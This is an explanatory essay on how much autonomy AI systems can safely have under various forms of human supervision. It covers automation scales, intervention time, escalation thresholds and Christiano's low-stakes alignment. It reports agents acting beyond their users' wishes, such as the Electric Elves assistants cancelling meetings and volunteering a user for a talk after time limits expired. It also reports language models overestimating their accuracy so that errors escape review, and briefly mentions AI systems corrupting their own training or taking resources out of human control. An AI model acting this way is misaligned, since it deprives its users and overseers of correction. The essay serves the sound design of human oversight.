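# Human supervision levels and the autonomy AI systems can safely exercise

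## Degrees of human supervision and degrees of autonomy

The autonomy of an AI system is the extent to which it acts without a person's involvement. Supervision means that a person, the supervisor, approves, watches, advises or corrects the system while it works. How much autonomy is safe depends heavily on what the supervisor can still do once something goes wrong. A call-centre assistant that cannot sort out a bill can pass the caller to a human colleague after a few minutes' wait. A driverless car in moving traffic may have to react within a second. Even if it has a remote operator, that person cannot understand what the cameras show in time to help.

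Two lengths of time describe the difference. Intervention time runs from the start of an error until a person's correction takes effect, and it includes noticing the error, waiting in any queue, understanding the situation, deciding and acting. Time to harm runs from the start of the error until it causes harm that nobody can prevent or undo. Intervention time is usually shorter than time to harm in the call centre, but often not in traffic. Engineers have graded automation since the 1970s, but nearly all of their scales grade something other than these two times.

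### Four ways to supervise

A person can supervise an AI system by approving actions before they happen, watching the system and interrupting it, responding to its requests for input, or reviewing its actions afterwards. Practitioners usually describe these roles with a metaphor about loops. In the common version, given in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), someone in the loop approves each decision, someone on the loop monitors and steps in on exceptions, and someone over the loop sets objectives and reviews aggregate performance. Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, find the metaphor unhelpful and replace it with a causal test, which amounts to asking what happens if the person does nothing. The person is a "gate" if the system then produces no output, and a "switch" if it goes ahead anyway, because they can redirect the process but it doesn't need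 them to continue.

When a system must wait for a person's approval before acting, the great advantage is that a slow supervisor causes only delay, provided the delay itself does no damage. But a person who has to approve hundreds of decisions starts to approve them without reading them. Baum and Laux do not consider someone who clicks "approve" on everything an overseer, even though no decision can go ahead without that click.

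When a supervisor's role is to watch a system and interrupt it, an error continues if the supervisor is slow or absent. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) divides this work into monitoring, deciding and intervening, where deciding to do nothing is a valid outcome. All three steps require time, a signal that distinguishes bad actions from merely unusual ones, and vigilance, which declines over a long, quiet shift. Moving a person from doing a job to watching a machine do it can make the person's task harder, because the watcher has to stay alert without the engagement of taking part.

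In escalation, the system chooses when to hand a case or a question to a person. This takes less of the supervisor's attention, but a system that does not detect its own error will not ask about it. If the system stops until the person answers, the person is a gate. If it carries on after a while with a fallback, the person is a switch. A fallback is whatever the system does on its own when it cannot continue normally and no person has taken over. It then determines the outcome, and the person's answer is a chance to improve on it.

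Reviewing afterwards means reading logs, auditing samples, and changing the system so that later cases go better. In the study behind *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* (2026), tutors read records of chats between students and an AI and gave structured feedback on its answers. By the time they reviewed a wrong answer, the student had already read it. If an office holds back a week's decisions until someone has reviewed the batch, Baum and Laux count that as real-time supervision with a delay, however long the wait, because the correction can still arrive before the decisions take effect.

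One person often supervises a system in several of these ways at once. Baum and Laux describe a car that needs its driver's confirmation to change lanes but picks its own route unless the driver overrides it. The driver is a gate for the first function and a switch for the second. Saying that a human supervises the car is therefore close to meaningless without naming the function.

### The scales and what they measure

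The oldest scale of automation still in wide use comes from Sheridan and Verplank (1978), who proposed ten levels in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, a review of how people control remote vehicles and mechanical arms on the seabed. In the condensed version most people know, the person does everything at level 1. Over the next few levels the computer offers options, narrows them down and then suggests one. At level 5 it carries out its suggestion if the person approves. At level 6 it acts unless the person vetoes the action within a limited time. Above that it acts first and informs the person less and less, until at level 10 it does the whole job alone.

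Baum and Laux point out that the step from level 5 to level 6 changes the supervisor's role from approving actions to vetoing them. If the supervisor is away, an action at level 5 waits until they return, while at level 6 it goes ahead. Level 6 is also the only level that mentions time, but it does not specify how much, so a ten-second veto window and a one-day veto window both count as level 6.

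Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, replaced the single scale of automation with four, one for each stage of a system's work: acquiring information, analysing it, selecting a decision and carrying it out. Designers can automate each stage to a different degree. A diagnostic tool might collect and analyse scans without help but leave every decision to a doctor, and a single number would describe that combination badly. They wanted designers to choose with care because automation "does not merely supplant but changes human activity". Like the single scale, the four scales measure how much of the work the machine does.

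The best-known scale of autonomy is for cars. SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (J3016, 2021) sorts driving automation into six levels according to who does which part of the driving.

| Level | Steering and speed | Watching the road and reacting | Coping when the system cannot continue |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Driver | Driver | Driver |
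| 1 | System does one, driver the other | Driver | Driver |
| 2 | System | Driver, with limited help from the system | Driver |
| 3 | System | System | A person who stands ready to take over |
| 4 | System | System | System |
| 5 | System, wherever a typically skilled driver could drive | System | System |

The important boundary for supervision is between Levels 3 and 4. The person in a Level 3 car does not have to watch the road but must take over when the car requests it. A Level 4 car must bring itself to a minimal risk condition, a stable state such as being parked at the roadside, even if the person is asleep. According to SAE International's *SAE revises levels of driving automation* (2021), this boundary caused enough confusion that clarifying it was a chief aim of the 2021 revision, which also defined terms for people who support a vehicle remotely. At Level 3, the car must issue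 its request "within sufficient time" and the person must respond "in a timely manner", but the definition does not specify a number of seconds for either.

J3016's levels describe the roles expected of the driver and the system, not how well they perform them. A driver who ignores the road while using Level 1 cruise control still has the driver's role but is neglecting it. A higher level also doesn't mean a more capable machine. Each feature below Level 5 has an operating domain, which is the set of places, speeds, weather and tasks its maker designed it for. SAE International treats this domain as a separate dimension that the levels incorporate for simplicity. Driverless airport shuttles on enclosed tracks have worked at Level 4 for decades, but a Level 3 car that copes with mixed traffic in bad weather is far harder to build.

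Software agents are programs in which an AI model carries out tasks with tools such as a web browser. The most influential recent scale for them grades the user's role. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) names five roles and illustrates each with the same request, for a report on the economic impact of generative AI in the United States. An operator plans and does most of the work, and the agent suggests searches or summarises a page on demand. A collaborator divides the tasks with the agent and can take over the agent's share at any moment. A consultant can comment on the agent's plan, pause it and ask for changes, but may be unable to take direct control. The agent contacts an approver only when it meets an obstacle, such as a missing password, or needs approval for a consequential action. An observer has an activity log and an emergency off switch.

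The agent in this example has the same model, tools and computation at every level. This illustrates the essay's main argument that autonomy is a design choice, distinct from the system's capability. A designer can make a very capable agent consult its user before each action, or let a weak one run a calculator all day unattended. An agent that seeks approval for each action on a long task is easy enough to build, contrary to the claim in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* that such approval is "impossible by construction". The limit is the attention of the person who has to read the requests.

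Approval is level 4 of 5 on Feng and colleagues' scale, but it sits in the middle of Sheridan and Verplank's 1978 scale, below the veto. Sheridan and Verplank's operator approves every action, whereas Feng's approver sees only the actions that somebody has marked as consequential, and the agent makes many smaller decisions without asking. Feng and colleagues concede that an agent may not reliably identify which actions it should ask about, and they worry about bored users who approve without reading.

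Companies have started to build on this work. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) uses the five roles to help sort a firm's own agents by risk. *Separating Capability from Permission* (2026), by Zheng, Dong and colleagues at ExxonMobil, grades what an agent can do and what it may do on two separate scales. An agent's capability limits how much autonomy it may have, and a review of risk, accountability and reversibility then determines the permitted level, from "hands on" through "eyes on" to "mind off". At the "eyes on" level, an agent may act if a person approves, if the action is reversible, or if some other safeguard limits the damage. For example, a change that a coding agent commits to a source-control archive counts as reversible, but a command to an industrial chemical process does not.

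Reversibility is the closest concept in these frameworks to time to harm, because if someone can still undo an action a week later, there is a week to notice the mistake. But it probably should not be part of an autonomy level. *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI* (2026) distinguishes between whether a person must approve an action, which the designer decides, and whether anyone can undo it, which is a property of the action itself. For example, an approval prompt asks a person to permit an action before a software agent carries it out, but it does not make a deleted database recoverable.

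### Why the scales leave out speed

*Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026) sorts the existing autonomy scales by whether they measure task performance, the agent's role, or the user's role. There is a fairly good reason that none of these is a duration. An engineer can specify a role before the system has run, but intervention time depends on who is on shift, how many other cases are waiting, what the supervisor was looking at, and the signal delay between supervisor and system. Time to harm varies just as much. J3016's example of Level 3 is a feature for slow stop-and-go traffic on a freeway. If a Level 3 feature operated at full motorway speed, a late response would do far more harm, but the level would be the same.

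Sheridan and Verplank described levels of automation to counter the popular notion that a system is either automated or not. Critics complained that the levels gave designers no guidance, and Sheridan replied in his later book, *Modeling Human–System Interaction*, that the original report was never intended to give any. Later users turned the descriptive levels into something like a ranking.

In *Limits of Safe AI Deployment*, Manheim and Homewood (2025) trace the faults of autonomy levels to a simplified reading of military strategist John Boyd's loop of observing, orienting, deciding and acting. The levels specify who decides and who acts, but the failures that critics report, such as a supervisor losing track of the situation, mostly arise in orienting, or working out what is going on. Orienting is part of intervention time, and it may well be the largest part for a person who has just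 looked up from something else.

Supervision can have its own scale, separate from autonomy. A 2015 workshop of the Alliance for Coastal Technologies (ACT) took this approach for uncrewed surface vessels, with three levels called attended, monitored and independent. In attended operation, people keep continuous watch and are ready to act at once. The operator chooses the level of supervision to suit the waters and the vessel's autonomy, so that the remaining risk is tolerable. A highly autonomous boat in a crowded harbour can therefore still have a full watch, a combination that a single scale for both autonomy and supervision cannot represent.

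### Continuous control and separate cases

How quickly a person must intervene depends mainly on the kind of work. Herrmann (2026), in *Intervenability as a Design Requirement for Autonomy and Oversight within Human-Centered AI*, distinguishes intervening in continuous real-time control from intervening in decisions about separate cases. Parking a car by hand is continuous control, because the driver judges the situation and corrects the steering or speed every 100 to 500 milliseconds. Reordering warehouse stock is a case decision, in which the AI proposes an order and a person can change the quantity or date before the supplier ships anything.

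When an AI system handles separate cases, there is a natural pause between its proposal and the execution, during which a supervisor can review the proposal. Continuous control has no such pause, because a car that receives no new command keeps rolling. Some work, such as monitoring a pump, falls in between. The software runs all the time, but each warning is a separate case, and the plant operator can check whether the pump is really failing before paying for a new one. The pause is also easy to remove. Herrmann mentions systems for detecting benefit fraud whose findings have consequences for people automatically, with no official able to step in.

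Herrmann also distinguishes intervention from the emergency stop. Some lorry drivers switch off their automatic braking assistant because it brakes when they don't want it to as cars merge closely in front of them, and then they forget to switch it back on. An intervention button would suspend the assistant for a set time, after which it would restart automatically. Herrmann grades such interventions by mental effort, from a simple pause to changes whose side effects spread across several processes. The grading is based on psychological theory and Herrmann did not test it experimentally, but it suggests why using a stop button is faster than making a considered correction.

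### When a person can override, and what to do otherwise

John McDermid, an engineer who directed a research programme on the safety of autonomous systems, writes in the University of York's *Human control of AI and autonomy* (2019) that a person can override a system only with enough time, knowledge and skill. The person needs time to understand what the system is about to do, and must know the system's limits, the consequences of its actions and its surroundings. This knowledge should come from somewhere other than the system, as when a judge who receives a recommended sentence consults case law. Supervisors whose only information is the system's output are liable to click "OK" automatically. Skill fades without practice, and supervisors get less practice as the automation improves.

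McDermid describes three arrangements. The first, human override, is the only one in which a person acts at the critical moment. The second is an automatic off switch. For example, computerised stock markets suspend trading in a share when its price leaves a set range, without a person having to notice. Such a switch works where stopping is harmless. The designers have to show that it detects trouble reliably, that it acts before harm occurs, and that the shutdown is safe.

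In the third arrangement, stopping at once would be dangerous, so the system must keep going until it reaches a state of minimum risk. A car may need a few tens of seconds to slow down and pull over. A ship may need several days to reach port, or it may hold its position and wait for a rescue crew. McDermid considers this the hardest arrangement to justify. The system must keep working safely after some part of it, possibly the AI, has already failed.

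McDermid argues that people remain in control in all three because somebody decides beforehand whether the system may operate at all. This is a very broad use of the word "control". Baum and Laux give the person a more specific role in similar cases. Automatic emergency braking is too quick for anyone to correct, but a person can adjust its sensitivity or trigger distance in advance, review how it behaved, and adjust it again. They call this anticipatory supervision and require that the settings stay open to revision, because a choice that nobody can revisit is design rather than supervision.

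### Control and oversight

Manheim and Homewood distinguish more sharply between measures taken before and after an event. They use "control" for operational measures that work in advance or in real time to prevent a failure. They use "oversight" for governance and review after the event, which detect failures, repair the damage or create incentives to do better. They class an alarm that calls a person to an anomaly as oversight, but it cannot prevent a failure unless that person also has a control to operate.

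Controlling a system without a person supervising at the moment of action requires setting its limits in advance. The electronics of a fuel-injection pump work too fast for anyone to supervise, so engineers define what is permitted in every relevant situation beforehand. They can do this because the pump is simple and its surroundings are known. Manheim and Homewood argue that designing such limits becomes impossible if the context shifts or the range of possible actions has no clear boundary. This applies to McDermid's second and third arrangements, because both need somebody to specify in advance what counts as trouble, which is much easier for a share price than for an agent with a web browser.

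Whether supervision counts as oversight or control depends on how the system is described. A factory line with a quality inspector at the end can be described as an automated process under oversight or as a single system of machines and people that contains its own control. Manheim and Homewood let management choose the description and ask only that the documents make clear how the supervision achieves its purpose.

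Writers differ on what counts as oversight and what counts as control. Baum and Laux's main example of human oversight, a phrase the European Union's AI Act also uses, is a trained person who watches a live system and can stop it. Manheim and Homewood would classify that person's interventions as control. A company that reports "human oversight" of its agents may therefore have someone who can stop them as they run, or someone who reads the logs afterward. Someone who reads the logs afterward can keep a mistake from happening again, but can reverse it only if it is still reversible by then.

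## When a system should act and when it should wait for a person

A supervisor's correction prevents harm only if it takes effect before the time to harm runs out. With the parts of intervention time written out, the condition is:

noticing + queueing + understanding + deciding + acting < time to harm

Delays add up, so one long delay can make shortening the others almost pointless. If a remote supervisor needs ten seconds to understand a camera image, cutting the latency (the signal delay) from half a second to a tenth of a second hardly matters. A slow detector also leaves the person less time to think.

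Engineers in older safety-critical fields work with the same condition. In *Fault Management Metrics*, a paper on how well spacecraft and rockets cope with their own faults, Johnson, Ghoshal and colleagues require a response to take effect before the fault defeats the goal it threatens. The time taken to detect the fault, diagnose it, decide what to do and respond counts against that limit. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has published an analysis that calculates the limit for a pressurized water reactor. In one simulated accident, the normal feedwater supply fails and an operator has to start the auxiliary supply by hand. The simulations showed how late the operator could act and still meet the safety criteria, and this left more time than the action needed. If the window were too short, the plant would need an automatic start instead. NRC's *Item B-17*, from 1978, concerned a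 time criterion for making that choice.

The time a person needs to correct a system and the time available before harm occurs both vary from case to case, so comparing their averages can mislead. Coles, Baweja and Jefferson (2024), in *Use of Expert Elicitation Guidance to Inform a Small-Scale Knowledge Judgment Application*, describe how nuclear risk analysts treat "time required" and "time available" as probability distributions. The chance that the time required exceeds the time available then counts towards the probability of human error. For example, suppose that a correction takes one minute on average and harm always follows after 90 seconds. If response times follow an exponential distribution, with many quick responses and a few very slow ones, 22% of corrections come too late, even though the average correction time is 30 seconds shorter than the time available.

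### The risk that remains under supervision

Suppose a system makes an error in a share e of its tasks, and each error costs L if nobody corrects it. Supervision prevents that loss only if somebody or something detects the error (probability d), help then arrives in time (t), and the person makes the right correction (c). The expected loss per task is then:

remaining risk = e · L · (1 − d · t · c)

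For example, with e = 2% and L = 200, the risk without supervision is 4 per task. Even if d, t and c are each 90%, supervision prevents only 73% of the loss, leaving a risk of about 1.1 per task.

This is a short version of the chain that Johnson and colleagues use. They start one step earlier, with coverage, the share of failures that a detector could in theory catch. They calculate the chain separately for each failure scenario and add up the results, weighted by probability, because the same fault may be obvious in one phase of a flight and invisible in another. For NASA's Space Launch System rocket, engineers had identified over 16,000 ways for parts to fail, which produced about 1,300 scenarios that could end the mission. Such a catalogue would be hard to write for a general-purpose AI agent, so any estimate of d for an agent is much rougher.

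Johnson and colleagues point out that every new detector can fail and trigger a response to a fault that doesn't exist. A more sensitive threshold catches more real failures but also raises more false alarms. A full risk estimate would therefore include the harm from needless interventions as well as the remaining risk. If people handle the alarms, false ones also lengthen the queue and reduce t for the real ones.

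Multiplying the probabilities is correct only if each one describes the cases that reach its step, and the steps often fail together. When the system raises its own alarms, the misunderstanding that caused an error can also suppress the alarm. When a storm or network fault affects many vehicles at once, they all request help within the same few minutes, so a value of t measured on ordinary days is too high for the day with the most errors. A supervisor who sees only the system's output tends to make the same mistakes as the system. A reviewer may be right in 95% of all cases but in only 60% of those the system got wrong, and c is the 60%. McDermid's University of York essay concludes that a system whose supervisors lack independent knowledge needs about as much assurance as one with an automatic off switch and no human override.

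### When asking is worth its cost

A system that can escalate has to choose between acting on its own judgement and asking. If it acts, the expected loss is p · L, where p is the probability that its intended action is wrong. If it asks, the person's time costs h, and waiting costs w per minute for an expected W minutes. The person may also give a wrong answer, with probability q. The system should therefore ask if:

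p · L > h + w · W + q · L

Dividing by L gives the threshold for p, which is q + (h + w · W) / L.

Suppose a wrong refund costs a company $200. Asking a colleague costs $4 for their time, $1 for the customer's annoyance during an expected two-minute wait (50 cents a minute), and $2 in expected errors, since the colleague gets 1% of such cases wrong. The total is $7, or 3.5% of $200, so the system should ask whenever its chance of being wrong is above 3.5%.

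If the error cost $20,000 instead, the threshold would fall to just over 1%. However large L becomes, the threshold can never fall below q, the person's error rate, so high stakes are no reason to ask a person who is wrong as often as the system. q must be measured on the cases the system passes on, which are usually harder than average.

Systems that choose between acting and asking are older than language models. *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (Horvitz, 1999) describes LookOut, an assistant for Microsoft's Outlook email program. LookOut estimated from the text of a message how likely the user was to want to schedule a meeting. It could then do nothing, ask, or open the calendar with its best guess filled in. Choosing the option with the highest expected value gave two probability thresholds. LookOut did nothing below the lower one, asked between them, and acted above the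 upper one. The thresholds depend on the user's situation. An unwanted calendar window is more annoying to someone concentrating on another task, which raises the probability needed for acting. A user in a hurry loses more if the assistant does nothing, which lowers that probability.

Recent versions for AI agents include different factors. *Act or Escalate?* (DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju, 2026) leaves out both waiting and the person's errors, so its agent asks when p exceeds h / L. In the refund example that threshold is 2%, and the agent would ask about many cases it should handle alone. *Knowing When to Ask for Help* (Shaikh, 2026) includes the helper's chance of error, but its helper is a stronger AI model rather than a person. It also counts the computing cost of finishing the task alone, which strengthens the case for handing over early.

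When waiting is harmful enough, a system should act instead of asking. Suppose a car is approaching an object that could be a plastic bag or a block of concrete. L, h and q are unchanged, but each second of waiting adds a loss of 50, and an answer takes four seconds. Asking now has an expected loss of 4 + 200 + 2 = 206, which is more than the 200 the car would lose if its guess were certain to be wrong. The threshold for asking is therefore a 103% chance of error, which is impossible, so the car should act on its best guess even if that guess is probably wrong.

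Assuming that each second of waiting adds the same harm is only a rough model of braking. Waiting does almost no harm until the last moment when braking would still help, and waiting past that moment results in the full loss, L. The waiting term then becomes roughly L times the chance that the person answers after that moment, which is the intervention-time condition again.

What the system does while it waits matters just as much. If a car brakes to a stop before asking a person for help, the delay holds up traffic but no longer risks a collision. A good fallback can therefore make it practical to ask in settings where waiting would otherwise be too risky.

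### Several agents and one supervisor

The rule treats W as given, but when several agents share a supervisor, each question makes the other agents wait longer. (The call-centre section includes calculations for such queues.) *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (Wang, Liu and Wang, 2026) models agents that each lack one piece of information, such as the latest acceptable delivery date for a purchase. An agent can search old records, ask the manager, or work on the parts of the task that don't depend on the answer. The model has separate penalties for interrupting the manager, for the time the manager takes to answer, and for delay to each task.

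They prove that no policy that looks at each task separately is optimal, because the urgency of one question depends on which others are waiting. They also show that an agent with plenty of other work can do better by asking sooner, even if it is no less certain, since it can work on something else while the manager answers and so loses little time by waiting.

An agent that has asked a person a question can keep searching the records while it waits, and withdraw the question if it finds the answer first. But each failed search makes it more likely that the answer isn't there, so the next search is less likely to succeed. Suppose the records have a 50% chance of containing the answer, and each search has a 50% chance of finding it if it's there. The first search has a 25% chance of success. If it fails, the second has a 17% chance, and if that fails too, the third has a 10% chance.

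Wang and colleagues propose a scheduling method that estimates how much each pair of tasks delays the other. In 864 simulated cases with three or four tasks, its average cost was 18% to 31% lower than that of three common rules for when to ask a manager. The simulations assume that the manager is always right and that the system knows the odds of finding an answer, so the gains come from better scheduling and depend on both assumptions.

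### When the system misjudges its own chance of error

In practice p is an estimate, usually made by the same system whose judgement is in doubt. Suppose that in the refund example the true probability of error is 10% but the system estimates 1%. It acts, at an expected loss of $20, when asking would have cost $7. The opposite mistake costs less here. If the true probability is 1% and the system estimates 10%, it spends $7 on a question to avoid an expected loss of $2. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju prove that a constant bias in either direction raises the expected cost, and that a larger bias raises it more.

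DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju also measured the bias in eight language models. The models predicted human decisions, such as whether a hotel guest would cancel or a lender would approve a loan, and then chose whether to act on the prediction or escalate it. Some prompts included the accuracy of a simple statistical rule for that kind of case, while the rest left the model to rely on its own estimate of its accuracy. The researchers inferred the accuracy each model implicitly assumed by comparing how often it escalated with and without the rule's accuracy in the prompt. The assumed accuracy was higher than the model's real accuracy in 201 of 304 combinations of model and condition (66%).

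A model's average accuracy estimate can be close to correct even when its estimates for individual conditions are far off. GPT-5-mini's implied accuracy averaged 80%, close to its real accuracy of 78%, but it was 38 points too low in one loan condition and 27 points too high in one condition about toxic comments. A supervisor of that model would receive many easy loan cases and miss many of the bad moderation decisions.

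The models also differed in how high the stated accuracy had to be before they escalated less than half the time. The threshold was about 53% for GPT-5-mini and 91% for GPT-5-nano, which is from the same company. A firm that swaps one for the other to save money could greatly change its supervisors' workload.

Training fixed part of this. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju fine-tuned a small model, Qwen3.5-9B, on worked examples of the cost calculation. It then made the right choice in nearly every case, including on a kind of task it hadn't been trained on. But the calculation started from an accuracy figure in the prompt. When they removed the figure, the model made one up, and its score dropped to about 84%. So the model had learned to do the calculation but not the harder task of estimating its own accuracy. Newer and larger models may well judge themselves better than these eight, and the exact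 percentages will date quickly. But CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, describes the general problem of building systems that "know what they don't know" as open.

Shaikh reaches a similar conclusion from theory. The proof bounds an escalation policy's excess cost by its miscalibration, the gap between its stated probabilities and the real frequencies. Improving the estimates is therefore worth more than refining the rule that uses them. The worst case is an agent that is confidently wrong, because it never asks for help. Shaikh also tested the method on a small coding model that could hand over to a larger one partway through an answer. At the same cost, this worked better than checking finished answers before deciding whether to hand over.

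One defence is to add triggers that do not depend on p. In *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), an agent escalates if its estimated chance of success is too low, if the action is irreversible, or if the cost exceeds a spending limit. The second and third triggers still work when the agent is confidently wrong, and they apply where L is likely to be large. The drawback is that the agent will regularly ask about actions that were fine. Somebody also has to list the irreversible actions, and an action missing from the list will not set off that trigger.

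### Asking, waiting and taking control back

Under the ask-or-act rule, a system chooses once between asking a person and acting, and assumes that the person will answer if asked. Scerri, Pynadath and Tambe (2002), in *Towards Adjustable Autonomy for the Real World*, studied what a system should do when an answer may not come. Their test case was Electric Elves, a set of office assistants at the University of Southern California's Information Sciences Institute. Each researcher had a software agent called Friday, which rescheduled meetings, found presenters and ordered lunch. Most often, Friday had to decide whether its user would get to a meeting on time. The user nearly always knew better than Friday, but could not always be reached. Replies took about five minutes on average when the user was at a workstation and about an hour when Friday had to use a handheld device.

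The first version learned from each user's past answers when to decide alone and when to ask. Once it had asked, it waited indefinitely, while the user's colleagues sat in the meeting room. The developers then added a time limit of five minutes, after which Friday decided for itself. This worked better at first, but around-the-clock use brought some dramatic failures:

- One Friday cancelled a meeting with the division director, because it had over-generalised from its training examples.
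- Another cancelled the group's weekly research meeting when the time limit expired and forced a decision.
- A third postponed a single meeting almost 50 times, by five minutes each time.
- A fourth volunteered its user for a presentation that he did not want to give, again after a time limit had expired.

In two of these cases, Friday made a bad decision because it was set to act on its own when the user did not answer within the time limit, even though the lack of an answer had not improved its judgement.

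Scerri and colleagues replaced the fixed limit with what they call transfer-of-control strategies, which are planned sequences of steps. H hands the decision to the human, A lets the agent decide, and D buys time by changing the arrangements, for instance by postponing the meeting for 15 minutes. So H alone means asking and waiting for as long as it takes. H(5)A means asking, waiting five minutes and then taking the decision back, and HDA adds a postponement in between. The expected utility of a strategy is:

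EU = ∫ P(t) · [Q(t) − C(t)] dt, from t = 0 to infinity

P(t) is the probability density of a decision at time t by whoever then has control. Q(t) is the expected quality of that decision, and C(t) is the cost of having waited until then. For a strategy that asks until time T and then lets the agent decide, the formula splits in two:

EU = ∫ P(t) · [Q_human(t) − C(t)] dt, from 0 to T, + (chance of no reply by T) · [Q_agent(T) − C(T)]

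The first part covers replies that come in time and the second covers the rest. Buying time subtracts a fixed cost and slows the growth of C. The model gave these values, in arbitrary units, for three situations:

| Situation | Decide alone (A) | Ask and wait indefinitely (H) | Ask, then decide (HA) | Ask, postpone, then decide (HDA) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small meeting, active participant in the office | 14.8 | −277 | 41.9 | 42.05 |
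| Small meeting, active participant away from the department | 14.8 | −6 × 10⁷ | 31.4 | 28.0 |
| Large meeting, passive participant away from the department | 14.6 | −2 × 10¹⁷ | 14.6 | 7.7 |

The enormous losses in the third column come from assuming that the penalty for waiting grows exponentially, so they should not be taken literally. The other columns are more informative. Asking first nearly triples the value when the user is in the office, but adds nothing when the user is far away and hardly matters to the meeting. Postponing helps a little in the first case and makes things worse in the other two.

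According to the model, the agent should take a decision back once the expected loss from waiting longer exceeds the advantage of the human's judgement over its own. If losses from waiting grow at a steady rate and the chance of a reply in the next minute stays the same, an agent that was right to ask should keep waiting indefinitely, because its prospects are the same after half an hour as at the start. A deadline makes sense only if something changes, for instance if the losses start to grow faster. Gaining extra time helps most when a reply is moderately likely, because a user who is about to answer doesn't need it and one who is out of reach won't use it.

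Scerri and colleagues implemented this with Markov decision processes, a standard method for planning under uncertainty. Ten users relied on Friday between June and December 2000, and it monitored nearly 700 meetings. For most users, about half of the meetings were delayed or cancelled, and Friday usually made at least half of the delays without asking. It also chose the presenter automatically in five of seven auctions for a speaking slot. The researchers report that the serious errors of the first version never recurred, and that the remaining mistakes were mostly questions asked a few minutes too early.

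This is encouraging but limited evidence of safety. The developers were among the users, there was no comparison group, and the worst possible outcome was an angry division director. Some of the improvement also came from hard limits. The designers gave a fourth postponement of the same meeting an infinite cost, and users could forbid particular actions, such as moving a meeting to lunchtime. The system also had side effects. Some people began to arrive a minute or two early in case Friday classed them as late and postponed the meeting, and users felt they had less privacy because their location was on a web page. *Electric Elves* (Tambe, Bowring and colleagues, 2008), a retrospective on the project, still counted privacy and social norms among the main lessons.

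One of their experiments shows that higher stakes are not always a reason to ask more questions. As the researchers increased the harm caused by keeping colleagues waiting, the number of situations in which Friday planned to ask rose and then fell. When waiting did little harm, Friday's own mistakes did little harm too, so it decided alone. When waiting did great harm, Friday could not risk a slow reply, so it also decided alone, although its judgement was poor. In the ask-or-act rule, a larger L is a reason to ask and a larger w is a reason not to, and in an emergency both are usually large.

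### Low-stakes and high-stakes errors

A system can also act without waiting for a person if its errors are small enough to correct afterwards. *Low-stakes alignment* (2021), by the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano, makes this idea precise. It defines a situation as low-stakes if no small number of decisions matters much, so that what matters is the system's average behaviour over a period much longer than it takes to collect new data and retrain it. Christiano wanted to isolate the research problem of finding a good objective to train an AI system on. He did not propose the condition as a test for deployment, but it works fairly well as one.

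In the formal version, ρ is the most damage a single decision can do compared with the best alternative, and k is the number of decisions the system makes before training on the latest data takes effect. The system can do at most ρ × k damage before it is corrected. For example, an assistant that can wrongly grant refunds of up to $20 and makes 5,000 decisions between updates can lose at most $100,000 before its developers correct it. Whether that is low-stakes depends on the size of the company.

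Christiano's target is for the system's total loss over T decisions, compared with a well-aligned system, to be no more than about ρ · k · √T. Since √T grows more slowly than T, a hundred times as many decisions allow only ten times the total loss, and the allowed average loss per decision shrinks towards zero. Mathematicians can prove a bound of this kind for simple (convex) learning problems. For neural networks, which are not convex, Christiano offers only heuristic reasons to expect something similar.

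In effect, k measures how long the whole development process takes to intervene, in decisions instead of minutes. A company that runs a thousand copies of a software agent multiplies k by a thousand, even if its engineers respond to problems just as quickly. An error that was low-stakes in a pilot project can therefore become high-stakes simply because more copies are running.

The condition also fails when a single decision can do serious harm. An agent that drafts emails may be low-stakes until it has permission to delete a database. Average performance is then the wrong measure, because good drafts don't make up for a disastrous deletion.

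A less obvious weakness is that retraining removes only the errors that someone recognises. Christiano concedes that feedback on some decisions takes years to arrive. The essay also describes a world with so many safeguards that any big change must happen in tiny steps over thousands of days. Each decision there is low-stakes, yet things could still go badly wrong "in a thousand tiny pieces" if people cannot understand what the AI is doing at each step. Supervisors would have plenty of time to respond but could not tell which steps were harmful. The definition also excludes any system that could quickly corrupt its own training or take resources out of human control, since retraining could then come too late or not work at all.

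Designers can often turn a high-stakes error into a low-stakes one without making the system more accurate. If deleted files stay recoverable for 30 days, a wrong deletion that would have ruined a business takes an hour to fix, provided somebody notices within the 30 days.

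## Call centres: a person can take over the conversation

Most mistakes in customer service are low-stakes because staff can correct them. If an AI agent orders a replacement in the wrong size or charges a fee twice, an employee can fix it the next day. The customer usually notices the mistake and has a reason to complain. A firm can therefore leave much of this work to software, provided that a person can take over when the software gets stuck and that the firm knows which mistakes are irreversible.

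### One call, step by step

Suppose a customer calls an online shop to ask for an $80 refund because a parcel hasn't arrived, and an AI agent answers. *Learning When to Automate* (2026), which models how to divide work between chatbots and staff, describes a typical arrangement in which the software takes every request first and a person handles the ones it can't resolve.

The agent first has to establish who is calling, which is harder by phone than in a chat window. *τ-Voice* (Ray, Dhandhania et al., 2026) describes a caller whose name the agent mishears because of background noise and an unfamiliar accent, so the identity check fails. The agent then has to ask for the spelling, hear each letter correctly and assemble the name. The check must be lenient enough for customers with bad lines or unusual accents to pass, but strict enough to keep strangers out of the account.

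Next, the agent either answers a question, such as when a parcel will arrive, or takes an action, which changes the firm's records through a software tool. *CAST* (2026) counts 15 tools in a simulated shop that researchers use to test such agents, seven of which can change data.

A call may pass from the AI agent to a person for several reasons, the simplest being that the caller asks. This works even when the agent is confidently wrong, but only if the caller suspects a mistake and knows they are talking to a machine. The agent may also escalate when its confidence is low, as in the ask-or-act rule, but this depends on how well it judges its own reliability. A forbidden action, such as a refund above a set amount, is a more dependable trigger because ordinary software can enforce the limit regardless of the agent's judgement. Distress is the least clear-cut trigger. An agent can listen for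 crying, threats or talk of self-harm, but it will miss distressed callers who sound calm and will sometimes send irritated customers who are in no danger to the front of the queue.

The person who takes over the call needs to know who the caller is, what the caller wants, and what the AI agent has already done and promised. Otherwise the caller has to start again, and the problem takes longer to understand. A summary from the agent is quick to read, but it repeats the agent's misunderstandings. If the agent mistook a stolen parcel for a late one, the summary will describe a late parcel. Staff can catch such errors more easily if they also see the transcript and the customer's account records.

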